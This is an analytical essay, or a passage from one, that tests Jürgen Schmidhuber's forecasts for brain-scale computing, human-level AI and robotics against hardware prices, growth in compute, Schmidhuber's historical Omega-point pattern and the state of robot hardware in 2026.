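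An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so 280,000 of them, less than 2 percent of the world's total, would supply 10,000 brain powers. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 each, they would cost about $7.3 billion, roughly a quarter of Epoch's estimate for the computing hardware in a one-gigawatt data centre. The largest AI sites have therefore very probably passed Schmidhuber's 2031 mark already. Low precision seems a fair basis for the comparison, since nobody has shown that a noisy synapse works to 64-bit accuracy.

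Dettmers would object to both measures, because he preferred a benchmark that involves much more movement of data. Tianhe-2 scored only 0.58 × 10^15 operations per second on it. From that score, he expected supercomputers to reach his brain estimate of 10^21 in 2037 at the earliest, and more realistically after 2080. LineShine now scores 22 × 10^15 on this benchmark, so the top score has doubled about every 2.1 years since 2015. If that continues, supercomputers will reach his estimate around 2059, between his two dates.

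### What a few thousand dollars buys

The table shows how much cheap hardware has improved since Schmidhuber wrote his 2017 essay. It compares the GTX 1080 Ti, a leading gaming card at the time, with two Nvidia devices from 2025. The RTX 5090 is a graphics card for gaming PCs, and the DGX Spark is a small desktop computer for AI developers. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and prices are those at launch.

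| | GTX 1080 Ti (2017) | RTX 5090 (2025) | DGX Spark (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $699 | $1,999 | $3,999 |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 11 | 105 | about 30 |
| Speed with 4-bit numbers | not supported | about 1,700 | about 500 |
| Memory | 11 GB | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| Largest network that fits | about 3 billion connections (32-bit) | about 60 billion (4-bit) | about 200 billion (4-bit) |

Nvidia advertises twice these 4-bit speeds. Its figures assume that half of the network's connections are zero, so that the chip can skip them.

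With 4-bit numbers, the RTX 5090 performs 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second. Whether that amounts to a brain depends on the estimate:

| Brain estimate | Operations per second | Brains in one RTX 5090 | Year a card at this price reaches one brain under the five-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 1.7 | Reached by 2025 |
| Implied by Schmidhuber in 2007 | 2.8 × 10^16 | 0.06 | 2031 |
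| Schmidhuber's 2017 ceiling | 10^20 | 0.00002 | 2049 |
| Dettmers's lower bound | 10^21 | 0.000002 | 2054 |

By Carlsmith's figure, the little device that Schmidhuber promised "very soon" in September 2022 went on sale less than two and a half years later, for $2,000 plus the cost of a PC. By the measure in Schmidhuber's own survey, a card at that price would only just match one brain in 2031, when he expected cheap devices to match many. Both results assume 4-bit arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, the card has a tenth of a brain's computing power even by Carlsmith's figure, and the dates in the last column become six years later.

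The 2017 forecast about connections is much further from coming true. At constant price, the five-year rule implies 63-fold growth from 2017 to 2026, from Schmidhuber's one billion connections to 63 billion. The RTX 5090 roughly matches that number, and the DGX Spark holds three times as many. But one billion was a low starting point for cheap hardware, since a $699 card could already hold about three billion.

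Connections per dollar are a better test, and by that measure progress has been slow. The RTX 5090 holds about 8 times as many connections per dollar as the 2017 card, and the DGX Spark about 13 times as many. The rule gives a 40-fold gain from 2017 to 2025. Adjusting for inflation would raise the actual gains by about 30 percent, still well short of 40-fold.

Nearly all the improvement came from storing each connection in 4 bits instead of 32. A dollar bought the same amount of memory in the RTX 5090 as in the 2017 card, and twice as much in the DGX Spark. Designers can hardly repeat that eightfold reduction in bits, so further improvement will have to come mainly from cheaper memory, but the 2026 shortage has raised memory prices.

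Holding 100,000 billion connections today would take about 500 DGX Sparks, costing $2 million. If connections per dollar grew at the rate of the five-year rule, a single $4,000 machine could hold them by 2039, three years before Schmidhuber's date. If memory per dollar doubled only every eight years, as the better of these two comparisons suggests, reaching that point would take more than 70 years. Three products are too few to establish a trend, but memory is clearly a bigger obstacle to the 2042 forecast than speed.

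## How near is human-level AI?

Schmidhuber's earliest date for superhuman AI came from a pattern in history and not from the price of computing. In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote that each major breakthrough in computer science had arrived about twice as fast as the one before:

- **1623:** Wilhelm Schickard builds the first mechanical calculator.
- **1834 to 1840:** Charles Babbage conceives a program-controlled computer.
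- **1931 to 1941:** Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing lay the theoretical foundations, and Konrad Zuse builds working machines.
- **1990:** Tim Berners-Lee creates the World Wide Web.

The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. If they keep halving, the next breakthrough comes in 2015, 25 years after the Web, and the one after that in 2027 or 2028. The infinitely many remaining gaps add up to only 50 years (25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + …), so the series ends 50 years after 1990, in 2040. Schmidhuber calls this end the Omega point, a term he took from the philosopher Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and in 2006 he expected it between 2030 and 2040.

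He then extended the pattern to all of human history, using an 80-year lifetime as the unit. Counting back from 2040, each turning point lies half as far away as the previous one:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans start to spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
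| 32 | 500 BC | Greek science, philosophy and democracy |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, printing in Europe |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern chemistry |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers and the Web |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Many computers outdo a brain in raw power |
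| 1/8 | 2030 | Self-improving machines? |

The last row is a question because Schmidhuber poses it as one. In his 2007 survey, he asks whether practical Gödel machines will start "a runaway evolution of continually self-improving superminds" by 2031, 100 years after Gödel's 1931 paper.

### What is left of the Omega point

Schmidhuber told his readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963, wants to witness the Omega point and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040, so he might be picking out patterns that suit him. The 80-year lifetime he uses as a unit would end in 2043 if counted from his birth.

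He also showed that someone in the past could easily have made the same mistake. A historian in 1525 might have listed Western printing (around 1444), Europe's rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If each later gap were half the one before, history would end around 1540.

His third objection is that human memory and history books may give equal space to longer and longer periods as they go further back, so that the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period from four to eight. Events would then seem to speed up towards the present in every age, even if their real pace never increased.

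If memory were the whole explanation, though, a list drawn up in 2006 should converge in about 2006, and Schmidhuber's converges in 2040. The older entries can't settle which date is right, because he allows an error of a little over 10 percent on each one. The year 1400 is 640 years before 2040 and 606 years before 2006, a difference of only 5 percent. The choice between the two dates therefore depends almost entirely on the entries from 1880 onwards. These are also the hardest to judge, since, as Schmidhuber concedes in the 2007 survey, the more recent an event is, the harder it is to assess its significance.

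The choice of events is also loose. He left the transistor off the computing list because he considered faster switches predictable progress, and including it would have broken the pattern. The Mongol Empire was at its largest around 1280, which is 19 percent off its place in the pattern. In a 2012 talk, transcribed in The Kurzweil Library's *When creative machines overtake man*, he made each interval a quarter of the previous one, going directly from the late 19th century to 2000. That version drops the first commercial computers and spacecraft from the main turning points and still ends in 2040.

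Technology does change far faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but the date doesn't hold up. The halving rule can't continue all the way to 2040 in any case, because it would require infinitely many breakthroughs in the final year. Self-improving machines may well take off around 2031, but the evidence for that has to come from AI itself.

### From small animals to people

Schmidhuber's later forecasts rely on his own research and on cheaper hardware. In an email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), a blogger asked him how likely it was that an AI at or below human level would make itself vastly more intelligent than humans within hours or days. He replied "High for the next few decades", mostly because, he said, some of his own work seemed close to achieving this.

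Commenting under the interview, the researcher Carl Shulman described a survey at a conference on general AI. The expected dates clustered within the next few decades, the remaining span of the respondents' careers, and fell off sharply after that. Shulman suspected that researchers assume their own technique will need a few decades to mature and that nobody will invent a different one, so they expect AI either by then or not for a very long time. Schmidhuber fits this pattern, since he has expected to succeed within his lifetime since he was a teenager. This is a reason to discount his dates, though they could still be right.

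Sceptics in the same discussion were no better at forecasting. Daniel Burfoot gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2150. He said it would be a huge milestone if a program could generate images of Manhattan's streets realistic enough to fool people, a goal that then seemed "impossibly distant". Image generators now do this routinely.

Most of Schmidhuber's statements about dates come from 2017. In April he told Deutsche Telekom that AI had not yet reached the level of a crow or a monkey. He thought reaching that level would take "another few years", perhaps more than five, but not many decades. He told BCG, a consulting firm, that researchers were "rather close to the final solution", because he believes about ten lines of simplified code can capture the essence of intelligence. In his Scientific American essay he expected AI to reach the level of a small animal first, then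 a monkey, then a human. In December he said he would be "very surprised" if no AI was smarter than people within a few decades, according to The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). The newspaper's introduction changed this to "the next two decades".

The claim that Schmidhuber expects the singularity in 30 years comes from an interview with Futurism in Dubai. "Singularity" is the reporter's word for the creation of a machine smarter than humans. In the part of his answer that the article quotes, Schmidhuber describes cheap devices with as many connections as a brain. He went on to say that AIs would become "super smart", but gave no date for that.

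Aiming for animal-level intelligence first was an old idea in robotics. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted robots with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard by 2010, able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He expected robots with human intellect by 2040.

### Language and mathematics came first

AI has not followed that order. By December 2026 it was solving mathematical research problems that had been open for decades, and often finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet no robot has the all-round competence of a crow, which can find food, build a nest and avoid predators in an unfamiliar place.

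Schmidhuber was too cautious in one respect. His 2007 survey forecast that by 2031 problem-solvers would beat most people in many commercially valuable domains. For work done on a computer, this came true about five years early. He was also right to tell BCG that larger versions of existing methods would produce many superhuman results even without new algorithms. He had LSTM in mind, but most of the language models that achieved these results use a newer design, the transformer.

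The forecast for small animals has gone badly. Nearly ten years after Schmidhuber said it would take "another few years", the field has been led by systems that first learned to imitate human text, not by the curious machines that were supposed to reach that level. He had described that kind of learning as insufficient for true AI, and in a sense he still does. On the Big Technology Podcast in July 2026, transcribed by StationLM, he said that a large language model by itself will clearly not lead to human-level AI. He argued that babies learn by experimenting, not by downloading the web. He thinks a large language model can serve as a "world model", which predicts what will happen after an action, while a second network, the controller, uses the predictions to plan.

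Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that builds world models, holds a similar view. According to The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he thinks reaching the intelligence of a dog is harder than going from there to a human. If LeCun is right, Schmidhuber's "soon after" was reasonable, but he expected the animal stage too early. The success of language models counts against using that stage as a milestone, because an observer who waited for monkey-level AI before taking human-level AI seriously would have missed most of the past decade's progress.

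How near human-level AI is depends heavily on what the term includes. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who once worked in Schmidhuber's lab, gives a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defines this as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028.

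Schmidhuber wouldn't accept either as human-level AI. According to the show notes of The Information Bottleneck's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he holds that today's systems are superhuman at tasks on a screen but can't fix a leaky pipe, and that there is no AGI until a robot can use human tools. On the podcast he said that AI now passes the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by typing questions, and he concluded that the test is a bad measure of intelligence. He says he has used plumbers as his example for decades, so by his account he hasn't changed his standard in response to recent AI.

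### How much of the progress came from cheap computing?

The success of language models can be used to test whether cheap computing leads to capable AI. Genewein gives yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware and three for algorithms, and growth in spending reportedly contributes another factor of 2.5. Multiplied together, these factors make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year.

Because the three factors multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

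| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth | Factor in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.5 | 17 percent | 8 |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 45 percent | 243 |
| More spending | 2.5 | 38 percent | 98 |
| All three | 11.25 | 100 percent | about 180,000 |

Cheaper hardware supplies only a sixth of the growth. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that hardware getting cheaper was the "dominant theme" in AI and would bring a millionfold gain in 30 years. At Genewein's rate, hardware alone would take 34 years to produce that gain, while all three sources of growth together would take less than six. This helps to explain how AI on screens could advance so far while cheap brain-sized networks were still far off.

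Much of what AI now does has not required brain-sized networks. The open models that trail the best models by a year or less fit on a single gaming graphics card, which holds less than a thousandth of the connections Schmidhuber counts in the cortex. The date when networks reach the brain's size is therefore a poor guide to when AI will match a person at a given task.

Schmidhuber reasonably replies that neither the algorithms nor the spending would have achieved much without cheap hardware. He told Deutsche Telekom that his group began its work in the 1990s but had to wait for computers 10,000 to 100,000 times faster before it could demonstrate what its algorithms could do. The chips that finally made neural networks fast came from Nvidia, which had developed them for video games.

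The reply is even stronger for spending, because no investor in 1991 could have made up for the missing hardware progress with money. By Schmidhuber's count, computing was ten million times more expensive then. The $30 billion of computing hardware in a one-gigawatt data centre would have cost $300,000 trillion at that price, more than a thousand times what the world produces in a year.

So cheap hardware was necessary, and over several decades it may well have mattered most. But nobody can predict the date of human-level AI from hardware prices alone, because it also depends on two factors that are changing faster. One of these, spending, can't keep growing at its current rate for long. If a company or country spent $500 billion on AI computing this year and multiplied that by 2.5 every year, in five years it would be spending nearly $50 trillion a year, a large part of the world economy.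 Without growth in spending, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year instead of 11, and hardware's share of that growth would rise to 27 percent.

### Robots and self-improving hardware

None of these figures covers robot bodies, which Schmidhuber now regards as the main obstacle. On the July podcast he guessed that today's walking robots were better than those of 25 years ago by "maybe a factor of three", while computing had become a million times cheaper in 30 years. He did not say what the factor of three measures. Taken literally, these figures mean that robots take about 52 years to improve tenfold, while computing takes five years to become ten times cheaper.

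His example was iCub, a childlike robot built in northern Italy. His team used it about 20 years ago to study curiosity. The robot set its own goals and invented its own experiments. After three experiments, a tendon or a finger broke, and a technician had to repair it.

Hands are the hardest part to copy. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. The article describes two robot hands, one with 17 tactile sensors and the other with 94. The human hand has about 180 times as many as the second, though a robot may not need that many to mend a pipe. The article concludes that making full use of current hardware would let robots do some economically useful tasks, but that automating nearly all physical work would require a large advance in hardware.

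Robot companies tend to emphasize a different problem. Fortune (2026) reports that the special difficulty in robotics is a lack of data. Language models learned from the internet, but no comparable record exists of robots handling objects. Deepak Pathak, whose company Skild is developing software to control any kind of robot, expects the winner to be the first company to put many robots to work, because those robots will collect the data that improve the next version. This explanation suits a software business, but it is compatible with Schmidhuber's. A robot that breaks after three experiments can't collect much data, so sturdier hardware would also help with the data shortage.

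Robots do useful work where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them. They operate at scale in ports, warehouses and factories, according to the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026). The experts it quotes agree with the optimistic title but say that robots for the home need further advances. Tom's Guide notes that most consumer robots are still lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners, so they do only some of the chores that Moravec expected of lizard-level robots by 2010. The same article quotes David Reger, the head of the German robot maker Neura Robotics, who expects robots to take over every physical task within two to five years. Reger has a commercial interest in this forecast, and nothing about today's robot hands supports so short a timescale for work like plumbing.

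Schmidhuber no longer gives a number of years. The podcast's host read out his 2017 forecast of a little robot that learns to assemble a smartphone by show and tell, and asked how far away it was. Schmidhuber answered that "we are getting closer and closer". He said he had co-founded NNAISENSE in 2014 to build AI for the physical world, and that this was probably too early. He still hopes to see it happen within his lifetime.

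The robot Schmidhuber is waiting for would only have to be clever enough to learn to operate existing machines, which it could then use to make more robots. From then on, he argues, machines could copy and improve themselves, which he calls a new kind of life. His technical note of September 2026 therefore separates self-improving software, which he says has become practical, from full self-improvement, which also requires hardware that improves itself. In 2007 he asked about self-improving machines in 2031. That date looks late for software, because AI that helps to build better AI already exists, but early for machines that build better machines.

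A first attempt to bring the two together, ENPIRE, appeared in June 2026. This software, developed by researchers at Nvidia, has physical robots repeatedly try something and learn from the result, as AI agents already do on computers. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) describes it as a crude self-improvement loop. It improves how the robots behave, but not their hands.

How long the physical part takes depends on whether AI can speed up the design of robot bodies as it has sped up programming. Schmidhuber's factor of three covers 25 years in which human engineers did nearly all the work. AI engineers could shorten the delay considerably if much of it came from a shortage of good ideas. But if it came from building, wearing out and rebuilding prototypes, better designers would still have to wait for the tests, and human-level AI in Schmidhuber's sense could arrive many years after machines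 have surpassed people at everything done on a computer.
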